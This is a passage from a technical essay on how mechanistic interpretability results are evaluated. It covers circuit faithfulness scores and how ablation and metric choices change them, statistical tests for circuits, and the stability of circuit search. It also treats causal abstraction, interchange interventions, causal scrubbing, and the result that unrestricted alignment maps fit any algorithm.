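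### Reading too much into a patching result

Researchers often leave such conditions out when they report their findings. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability claims go beyond their evidence. They use the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causal questions. An associational question is whether A goes with B, an interventional question is whether changing A changes B, and a counterfactual question is whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case.

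In one of Joshi and colleagues' case studies, a researcher patches a set of components S, finds that the average output changes, and writes that S is "the" mechanism for the behaviour. That claim goes beyond the evidence because it implies that the behaviour would have failed without S and that no other set of components could have produced it. Joshi and colleagues cite backup heads and the Hydra effect as reasons to doubt both implications. They recommend testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, using denoising to test sufficiency and noising to test necessity.

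To see how common the problem is, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung the claim's wording suggested. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This was a pilot study, and its result depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

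Joshi and colleagues are right that an average effect does not establish necessity on any given input. But they also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too strong for a single ablation in a known network. Under their formula, S is necessary for a particular input if setting S to zero would have changed the output. Anyone with access to the network can check this by running it once more with S set to zero. The extra run cannot establish whether zero was the right replacement, or whether the backups should have been free to respond. However, they say that a claim of necessity has to specify what is held fixed, and a researcher who specifies this can usually test the claim.

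Uniqueness is much harder to establish. In the OR network, someone who found {A} first could confirm that it is sufficient on every input and never learn that {B} works equally well. A completeness test would reveal B, but researchers can only sample the subsets of a large circuit, and a sample can miss a lot, as the greedy search on the name-picking circuit shows.

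## How the choice of test changes the score

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their name-picking circuit depends on their test as well as on the 26 heads in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to well above 100%. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. A faithfulness score therefore describes a circuit together with a test, and we need to know how each choice in the test affects the score to interpret it.

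### What replaces an ablated activation

The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero, which requires no extra data. But zero is not a neutral value for most components. If a head outputs nearly the same vector on every sentence, that vector carries almost no information about the sentence, but later layers may still depend on it, so setting it to zero can disrupt them.

Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it keeps whatever the averaged inputs have in common. But the average may be a value the component never takes, and it depends on which inputs are averaged. The name-picking circuit's score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more sentences.

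Resample ablation patches in a component's value from a different input, so the replacement is a value the component really takes. But that value carries information about the other input, which can push the output towards a wrong answer. For the name-picking circuit, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers ablated whole heads. An optimised ablation uses the constant that harms the model's performance least, so the damage reflects lost information rather than a badly chosen replacement. Finding the constant takes extra computation, and a constant fitted to the task may help the circuit, for instance by favouring an answer that many prompts share.

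Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change how well a circuit search method scores. They use a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler called Tracr generated its weights from a program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the tokens' positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes them, so under that test the connection is essential. Earlier researchers had evaluated three automatic search methods that resample, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead, all three methods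 recovered it perfectly.

The two circuits explain different things, so neither is wrong. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the name-picking circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation if it should explain only how the model picks the right name, given that it will predict one.

### Removing heads or removing connections

Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, but we can change what only one of them receives by ablating a connection. Suppose an explanation says that head A passes information to head B, and B passes information to head C. If we ablate every head except these three, a direct connection from A to C still works, and the circuit may succeed because of it. To test the explanation as stated, we have to ablate connections, including the one from A to C.

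Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but scored it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated connections instead, and lower scores when they stopped distinguishing between token positions. The test that best matches the original hypothesis ablates connections at specific positions, and it gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, which could happen if the circuit leaves out some of the components that push against the answer.

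### What to measure in the output

The logit difference suits a question such as "why Mary rather than John?" because it ignores all other words. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's probabilities p with the circuit's probabilities q over the whole vocabulary:

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)), summed over all words w.

Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 1.1%, while the circuit gives them 6% and 0.11%. The logit difference is 4 in both cases, but if the other words keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is about 1.06, where 0 would be an exact match. KL divergence therefore detects the fall in probability, but it also increases with differences that have nothing to do with names. Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first, is the easiest of the three to understand, but it treats a logit difference of 0.1 the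 same as one of 4.

To compare scores across tasks, researchers usually rescale them. If F(∅) is the score with every component ablated, the normalised faithfulness of a circuit C in a model M is

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

The normalised score is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. If F(M) = 4, F(C) = 3 and F(∅) = 1, the normalised score is 2/3, whereas the plain ratio of circuit to model is 3/4. The replacement activations also affect the baseline, F(∅). If they come from prompts with the opposite answer, F(∅) may be about −4. A circuit with F(C) = 0, which favours neither name, then scores (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 50%.

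### When an average hides the errors

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on every prompt and F(∅) is 0. A circuit gives 8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Its average is 4, so its normalised score is 4/4 = 1, which is perfect faithfulness. But the circuit is off by 4 on every prompt, and on half of them it has no preference between the two answers. Normalising each prompt separately doesn't help, because the ratios are 2 and 0, which also average to 1. Taking the absolute value of each error before averaging does reveal the failure, because the mean absolute error is 4, as large as the full model's logit difference.

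The order of dividing and averaging matters when the model's own score varies from prompt to prompt. Take two prompts on which the model scores 4 and 0.1 and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the name-picking circuit's score was substantially higher, and on a few prompts it was in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

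Some of this spread comes from dividing by small numbers. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a separate circuit for each sentence in a task where GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections had a normalised error of 0.27, while a larger circuit had an error of about 80. The extreme errors usually occurred where the model had almost no preference, and the unnormalised errors there tended to be smaller than elsewhere. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the variation between sentences largely benign. This explains the outliers well, but it does not justify dismissing the errors of a circuit that gives 8 and 0 where the model always gives 4. Reporting the unnormalised error as well lets readers distinguish the two cases.

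### Statistical tests for a circuit

A score of 87% also doesn't tell us whether the remaining 13% matters. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put three strict requirements on a circuit and test each one statistically:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts. The probability that it does so must be within 0.1 of 1/2.
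- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a superfluous one. To estimate the effect of superfluous connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six published circuits. The two that Tracr compiled passed all three. A circuit that continues repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The name-picking circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 circuit that completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They could remove about 20% of the name-picking circuit's connections and about half of the year circuit's without losing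 faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model.

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. The circuit that gives 8 and 0 passes because it beats the model on exactly half of the prompts, but a circuit that falls short of the model by 0.001 on every prompt fails. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data are too weak to reject it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

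The type of ablation also mattered here. When the ablation patched in activations from corrupted prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the name-picking circuit or only the year circuit. This strange result disappeared with zero ablation.

### Similar scores from different circuits

So far the circuit has been fixed, but automatic methods also have to find it, and the result may differ with each sample of prompts. A common method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which avoids a separate run for every connection. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the normal and the corrupted input. Both methods then keep the connections with the largest estimated effects.

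Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results of circuit search are on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

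One cause is that a connection's true effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, where the researchers computed the effects exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The search settings also matter. On the year task, Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on one Llama model, and six of them produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of the prompts. Yet two of these six circuits, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). A good score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the right connections. However, the index counts all connections equally, so it may miss a stable core, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

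Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped more than those from bootstrapped datasets, with an average index of 0.80. Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates in the verb task whose circuits barely overlapped. Both results can hold, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits for whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences. A circuit averaged over many phrasings can be stable even if it blends several mechanisms. Wu and colleagues infer that models use redundant algorithms, but this goes further than their data, because different connections can carry out the same algorithm. They also infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, which is a good reason to name the templates that a circuit covers.

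### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, fixes many of these choices. As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, it covers name-picking, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It patches everything outside the circuit from a fixed counterfactual prompt and measures the normalised logit difference. A method has to supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. If f(s) is the faithfulness of the circuit of size s, the benchmark approximates two areas:

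CPR = ∫ f(s) ds and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(s)| ds.

A higher CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is better, so overshooting improves the score. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is best at 0 and penalises deviations in both directions, which makes it more relevant to explanation. But it takes the absolute value for each circuit size, not for each prompt. If f is computed from averages over prompts, the circuit that gives 8 and 0 still looks perfect.

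Since f − 1 is never larger than |1 − f|, the CPR of a set of circuits cannot exceed 1 plus their CMD. But on name-picking in Gemma 2, one version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These two scores must come from different selections of components, so they do not show that one circuit does well on both measures.

Three teams entered eight methods in the 2025 competition, and none was best in every case. A method that discards connections whose effects change sign between resampled datasets had CMDs of 0.01 to 0.04 on name-picking, where random circuits scored about 0.7. On multiple-choice questions about colours in Llama 3.1, the same method scored 0.45, compared with 0.14 or less for ordinary EAP-IG. Searching with one ablation and testing with another also sometimes changed the score. On name-picking in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with the counterfactual patching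 that the benchmark uses for scoring, but 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimised ablation. On Qwen 2.5, the three versions scored nearly the same.

Newer methods also rank differently depending on the metric. In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* compared its own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on the benchmark's public test prompts. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but JuntaLearner had the better CMD. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR came from overshoot, the part of the area where f is above 1. Which method is ahead therefore depends on whether exceeding the model's own preference counts as success.

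The benchmark includes only tasks on which a model is at least 75% accurate, but the model still answers some prompts incorrectly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates these from the prompts it answers correctly. On the harder science questions, for example, Llama answers 464 of the 586 public test prompts correctly and 122 incorrectly. An average over all 586 mostly reflects the correct answers, so a circuit could score well without explaining any of the errors.

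### Why exact answers are hard to get

Testing a circuit on one prompt with one replacement takes a single run. Proving that it is sufficient for every input in a continuous region is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all networks. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is harder still because there are so many candidates. In GPT-2 small, the 144 attention heads alone have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, about 2 × 10⁴³.

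Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, describe the same difficulty for sets of input features that guarantee a prediction. In the worst case, finding the smallest such set takes exponentially many proofs, each of them NP-hard. They cite Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025), among others, for showing that the problem stays hard even in networks with a single hidden layer. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, even when an approximate answer is enough.

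An easier goal is to find a set from which no feature can be removed, even if some other set is smaller. A greedy search does this by trying to drop each feature once, which takes one proof per feature, but Bassan and colleagues note that this too works only for relatively small networks. For neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate small networks that each read one feature, they can find the smallest set after some preprocessing, with a number of proofs that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The method works only because the features don't interact, so it does not carry over to transformers.

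Greedy removal can also stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Suppose again that A adds 2 to the score, D adds 1 and E subtracts 1, and that a circuit is sufficient if it scores exactly 2. The circuit {A, D, E} scores 2, and dropping any one part changes the score, so the search stops there. But dropping D and E together leaves {A}, which also scores 2. Such cases arise because adding a part to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) allow for them in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, where they search for circuits in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They count a circuit as minimal if dropping any single part makes it insufficient. They judge sufficiency by patching on sample prompts, so the circuits they find may not be sufficient on other inputs.

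Guarantees exist for narrower claims. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes concurrent work by Hadad and colleagues, who use formal verification to prove that a fixed circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input. The paper's own method guarantees that the search returns the same circuit structure after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured, but a stable circuit can still be unfaithful. Unlike a compact proof, neither guarantee bounds the model's accuracy.

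### What a score has to come with

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating and the class of interventions they use. For a circuit's score, that means filling in a table like this one, which does so for the 87%:

| What to state | The name-picking circuit |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Logit of the right name minus logit of the repeated name |
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates |
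| Size of the circuit | 26 of 144 heads, with all MLPs intact |
| What the test ablates | Heads, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them |
| Replacement | Average over sentences with three unrelated names |
| Order of averaging | Average over sentences first, then divide |
| Score of the empty circuit | Not subtracted |
| Spread across prompts | Not reported |

If an automatic search found the circuit, the table should also list the search settings, the ablation used in the search, and how stable the result is when the prompts are resampled. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrapped datasets. When two circuits for the same model and task have scores from different tests, the simplest way to compare them is to run both through the same test, which usually takes far less work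 than finding either circuit.

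## Testing a claimed algorithm step by step

A circuit is a list of components, and the tests so far do not check what those components compute. Wang and colleagues also claim that the network follows an algorithm to pick a name, finding the one that occurs twice and predicting the other. Their faithfulness score would have been the same if they had attributed a different algorithm to the same 26 heads. To test the algorithm, a researcher has to change one of its intermediate values inside the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

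### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

The theory behind this test describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of these functions with constants. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined what makes one causal model a more abstract version of another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a method for analysing networks.

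Let L be the network and H the algorithm. The alignment map, τ, matches activations to the algorithm's variables and translates each pattern of activations into a value. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the requirement as

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)),

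for every intervention i in a stated set. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the two routes always agree, the algorithm gives correct answers to a range of what-if questions about the network, which is what Woodward asks of an explanation.

Beckers and Halpern also defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons and the groups do not overlap. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with a small hand-built network for a task known as hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Two neurons in the first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ encode the first pair. Both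 are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they do not. This pair of neurons therefore stands for the variable "the first two objects match", which is true when the two activations are equal. The map discards how far apart x₁ and x₂ are, and it may do so only if that detail makes no difference to the algorithm's later steps. (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) restates several such definitions in category theory.)

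### Swapping one intermediate value

Geiger and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y at location L₁, keeps z at L₂, and then adds S and z. They test this with an interchange intervention, which patches the algorithm and the network in parallel.

In this example, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). We run the algorithm on the base input but set S to its value on the source input, 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm then outputs 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. We run the network on the source input, record the activation at L₁, and insert it at L₁ while running the network on the base input. If L₁ plays the role of S, the network must also output 12.

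One successful swap proves little. Each digit of this source is 3 higher than the matching digit of the base, so the output would also be 12 if L₁ supplied x and z, or y and z. A less regular source, such as (4, 6, 9), separates all the possibilities:

| What L₁ supplies | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
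| x and y | 12 | 13 |
| x and z | 12 | 15 |
| y and z | 12 | 16 |
| all three | 15 | 19 |

The full claim is that the network and the algorithm agree for every base and every source, which makes a million ordered pairs for the 1,000 inputs. Geiger and colleagues show that if the network and the algorithm agree on all of these pairs, and on the corresponding swaps of z at L₂, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

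Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. It needs a baseline because, even if L₁ had no effect, the output would still match the prediction whenever the base and the source had the same x + y, which is true of 6.7% of pairs. On a yes-or-no task, the baseline is often about 50%.

A network can get a perfect score without having added x and y by L₁. Suppose L₁ holds x and y in separate neurons, and a later layer adds all three digits. The first swap still gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and every other swap also gives the output the algorithm predicts. This network has the same abstraction under the definition, because the map can assign the same value to 4 + 5 and 3 + 6. Finding where the addition happens requires a finer test, such as swapping only the neurons that carry x.

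Geiger and colleagues applied the method to models that decide whether one sentence, such as "every baker eats no bread", entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They hypothesized that a model works out the relation between matching phrases and then combines these relations. A model based on Google's language model BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly and partly followed this structure. A simpler network answered 46% correctly and showed no sign of it.

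### Learned alignment maps and near misses

Trained networks often spread one variable over many neurons, and swapping neurons then fails even if the hypothesis is right. For example, suppose two neurons in the adding network hold

n₁ = S + 2z and n₂ = 2S + z,

and the output is (n₁ + n₂)/3, which equals S + z. On the base (1, 2, 3), both neurons are 9. On the source (4, 5, 6), they are 21 and 24. Swapping only the first neuron gives (21 + 9)/3 = 10, and swapping only the second gives 11. But S is still there, as (2n₂ − n₁)/3. If we translate the two neurons into S and z, change S from 3 to 9, and translate back, the neurons become 15 and 21 and the output is 12.

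Researchers seldom know the right translation in advance, so they learn it. In distributed alignment search, a later method by Geiger and colleagues, the researcher fixes the network's weights and the number of coordinates assigned to each variable. The researcher then uses gradient descent to search for a rotation of the activation space under which swapping those coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answers, and scores the result on swaps not used in the search. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger's team could not find groups of neurons that matched the two comparisons, but they found the comparisons after rotating the activation space.

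Few trained networks pass every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as aiming at approximate causal abstraction, which does not require exact agreement. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) formalise the idea as graded faithfulness in *Causal Abstraction*. An accuracy of 94% does not show whether the failures are scattered or all involve one kind of input.

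A more accurate algorithm may not be a better explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that handles hierarchical equality correctly except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with this exception written into it fits the network perfectly. The clean algorithm fits slightly worse, but it lets us describe the exception as a mistake, in which the network represents the pair as matching when it does not and so gives the wrong answer. They give no rule for when to prefer the less accurate algorithm, and choosing by interchange intervention accuracy alone would always select the one with the exception.

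### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a value and checks that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Causal scrubbing instead involves replacing activations with others that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true, and checking that the model still performs well. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the method in 2022.

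Suppose the adding network again receives the input (1, 2, 3). If L₁ matters only through x + y, the researcher can replace its activation with the one from any input whose first two digits sum to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). If L₂ matters only through z, its activation can come from any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 7, 3). When the researcher makes both replacements at once, the output should still be 6.

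The procedure then moves one step back. The activation at L₁ now comes from (0, 3, 8). The activations that carry x to L₁ can come from any input with x = 0, and those that carry y can come from any input with y = 3. Any other activation that feeds into L₁, such as one carrying z, comes from a random input, because under the hypothesis it makes no difference. By the time the procedure reaches the inputs, a single run may combine activations from many of them. If the hypothesis leaves out something the model relies on, this mixing destroys it and the loss (the measure of error used in training) usually rises.

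The result is usually reported as the share of the loss recovered:

recovered loss = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model).

L_model is the model's ordinary loss, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements. L_baseline is the loss when the output carries no information about the input, such as when the researcher shuffles the outputs among the inputs.

The Redwood team tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They hypothesized that it checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and whether any bracket closes before it has opened. The first version of the hypothesis recovered much of the loss but clearly not all of it, so they refined their description of what the early layers pass on.

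They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. In this account, an early head records at each position which token came before it. A later head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. In a two-layer model, this hypothesis recovered only about a third of the loss. A looser hypothesis, in which information also reaches the induction heads by other routes, recovered nearly nine-tenths. The result is a good argument for testing even accounts that look convincing, although the hypothesis that did well was also vaguer.

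Vagueness matters because recovered loss does not penalise a hypothesis for treating too few activations as interchangeable. At the extreme, a hypothesis that treats each activation as interchangeable only with itself explains nothing, but it recovers 100% of the loss because scrubbing with it changes nothing.

A wrong hypothesis can also score 100% because its errors cancel. Suppose a, b and c are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The right answer is a + b + c, but the model outputs a + b − c. Its error is always 2c, so its mean squared error is 4. Shuffling its outputs among the inputs gives a mean squared error of 6. Now consider the hypothesis that only a matters. Scrubbing replaces b and c with random values b′ and c′, and the error becomes

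(a + b + c) − (a + b′ − c′) = b + c − b′ + c′.

These are four independent terms with a mean square of 1 each, so the loss is again 4 and the recovered loss is (6 − 4)/(6 − 4) = 100%. Yet the output depends on b and c on every input. Scrubbing b alone raises the loss from 4 to 6 because it removes information that helped, while scrubbing c alone lowers the loss from 4 to 2 because it removes information that hurt. These effects cancel when we scrub both.

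Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the model's own outputs instead of the right answers fixes the problem in this example. Their mean squared difference is 4. A perfect match would give 0 and shuffled outputs would give 6, so the hypothesis recovers only a third of that gap.

### Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the alignment map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is empty, because any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They allow any invertible map on each layer, consider the kind of swaps that distributed alignment search uses, and make five assumptions:

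- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This holds for text and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, with no ties.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
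- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second and third assumptions are the most demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models because some can never rank certain tokens first, though this seems to be rare.

The proof builds the map as a lookup table. Because no layer loses information, the activations in a layer identify the input that produced them. There are countably many such activations but uncountably many real numbers, so we can choose new coordinates in which every coordinate has a different value for each input. The coordinate assigned to S, like every other coordinate, then identifies the whole input, so we can look up x + y from it.

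A swap now produces a combination that never occurs on an ordinary run, with one coordinate identifying the source (4, 5, 6) and the rest identifying the base (1, 2, 3). This combination is enough to work out that the algorithm would output 12. To translate it back into activations, we pick any unused setting from which the network outputs 12. The third assumption guarantees enough such settings for all the combinations. We do the same for every other combination, layer by layer, and the network passes every test, even though the map computes the algorithm's answers and the network only has to be able to output them.

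The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible but invertible neural networks as alignment maps. With rotations, the two comparisons in the hierarchical equality task had seemed easy to locate in early layers and hard to locate in the last one. With the flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It was still above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

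They got a more striking result on name-picking in Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. This order determines whether the answer is the second name or the first. Models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn the task, and the model with 410 million begins to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. But flexible maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. It can happen because the measure counts only runs with a swap, in which the map can write the right answer into the activations.

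The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects implement practically any computation. Critics usually replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Sutter and colleagues' result is stronger because their maps satisfy causal requirements of this kind.

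### Limiting the map

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues themselves provide good evidence for this, from networks whose algorithm they knew in advance. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are each true when a pair of inputs matches. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then joins them with "or". Another computes Q and "P or R", then joins them with "and". The two always give the same answer. They trained one network to follow the first algorithm and another to follow the second, using a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

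In the layer where the algorithm had been built in, rotations were enough to identify the correct algorithm in both networks. Its accuracy was essentially perfect, while the rival's was about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With flexible maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly. Similarly, only the fully trained Pythia model came close to perfect accuracy under a rotation.

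But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, which could be wrong. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store the items in a way that no linear map can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model as of 2025. Sutter and colleagues lean towards thinking that linear maps are right for name-picking, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. If linear maps fail on a network, the score does not show whether the algorithm is absent or its variables are stored non-linearly.

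A linear map can also perform part of the computation it appears to find in the network. Suppose a layer of the adding network holds the finished total T = x + y + z in one neuron, which alone determines the output, and a leftover copy of z in another neuron, which later layers ignore. The linear map S = T − z appears to find x + y. To swap S, we take 15 − 6 = 9 from the source, keep z = 3 from the base, and translate back to T = 9 + 3 = 12. Every swap succeeds, but the final addition takes place in the map, because the network had finished adding before this layer. A pure rotation cannot do this exactly, but if the leftover neuron holds 10z instead of z, a rotation of about six degrees gets close enough that every swap gives the right total after rounding.

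### Testing on new inputs

Another response is to test the map on new inputs, since a lookup table has no entries for them. In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When they repeated the experiment with separate sets of names, the flexible map failed on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, it was still perfect, and a rotation scored reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that had not.

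It is less clear whether new inputs can also distinguish two algorithms in a trained network. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the flexible maps fitted both algorithms even though the test inputs were freshly drawn random vectors, so new examples of the same kind were not enough. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a result's equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available interventions cannot tell apart. For the flexible maps, that set contained both algorithms.

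Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They are willing to grant that a network implements every algorithm that can be found in it using some map, because each such map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. They apply this even to a circuit that solves hierarchical equality by checking whether the first pair matches and, separately, computing the final answer from all four objects. No part of this circuit checks whether the second pair matches, but a map can recover that variable by comparing the two results. Many people would deny that the circuit uses the step-by-step algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that it does implement the algorithm, but that a true claim of implementation may explain very little.

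In their view, such a claim is explanatory because it helps predict what the system will do on unfamiliar inputs or after more training. A child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. A map fitted to the network's own way of encoding "same" could predict this kind of generalization, unlike an arbitrary map. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables and could then predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

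They are less convincing when they suggest that the troublesome maps are hard to find in practice. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That was true for one algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50%. For most of the other algorithms, the same kind of map was nearly perfect.

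If a network implements every algorithm for the task, interventions on a fixed set of inputs cannot show which one explains its behaviour. The choice then depends on how simple the map between the network and the algorithm is and how successful its predictions are. A practical safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as high, the score reflects the power of the map.

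### Can patching a subspace create an illusion?

A related dispute concerns linear maps in particular. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that patching a direction in activation space can change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how. It outputs its input, x, and its neurons are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, with output 2h₂ + h₃.

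The first neuron has no connection to the output. The second has one but is always 0. The third does all the work.

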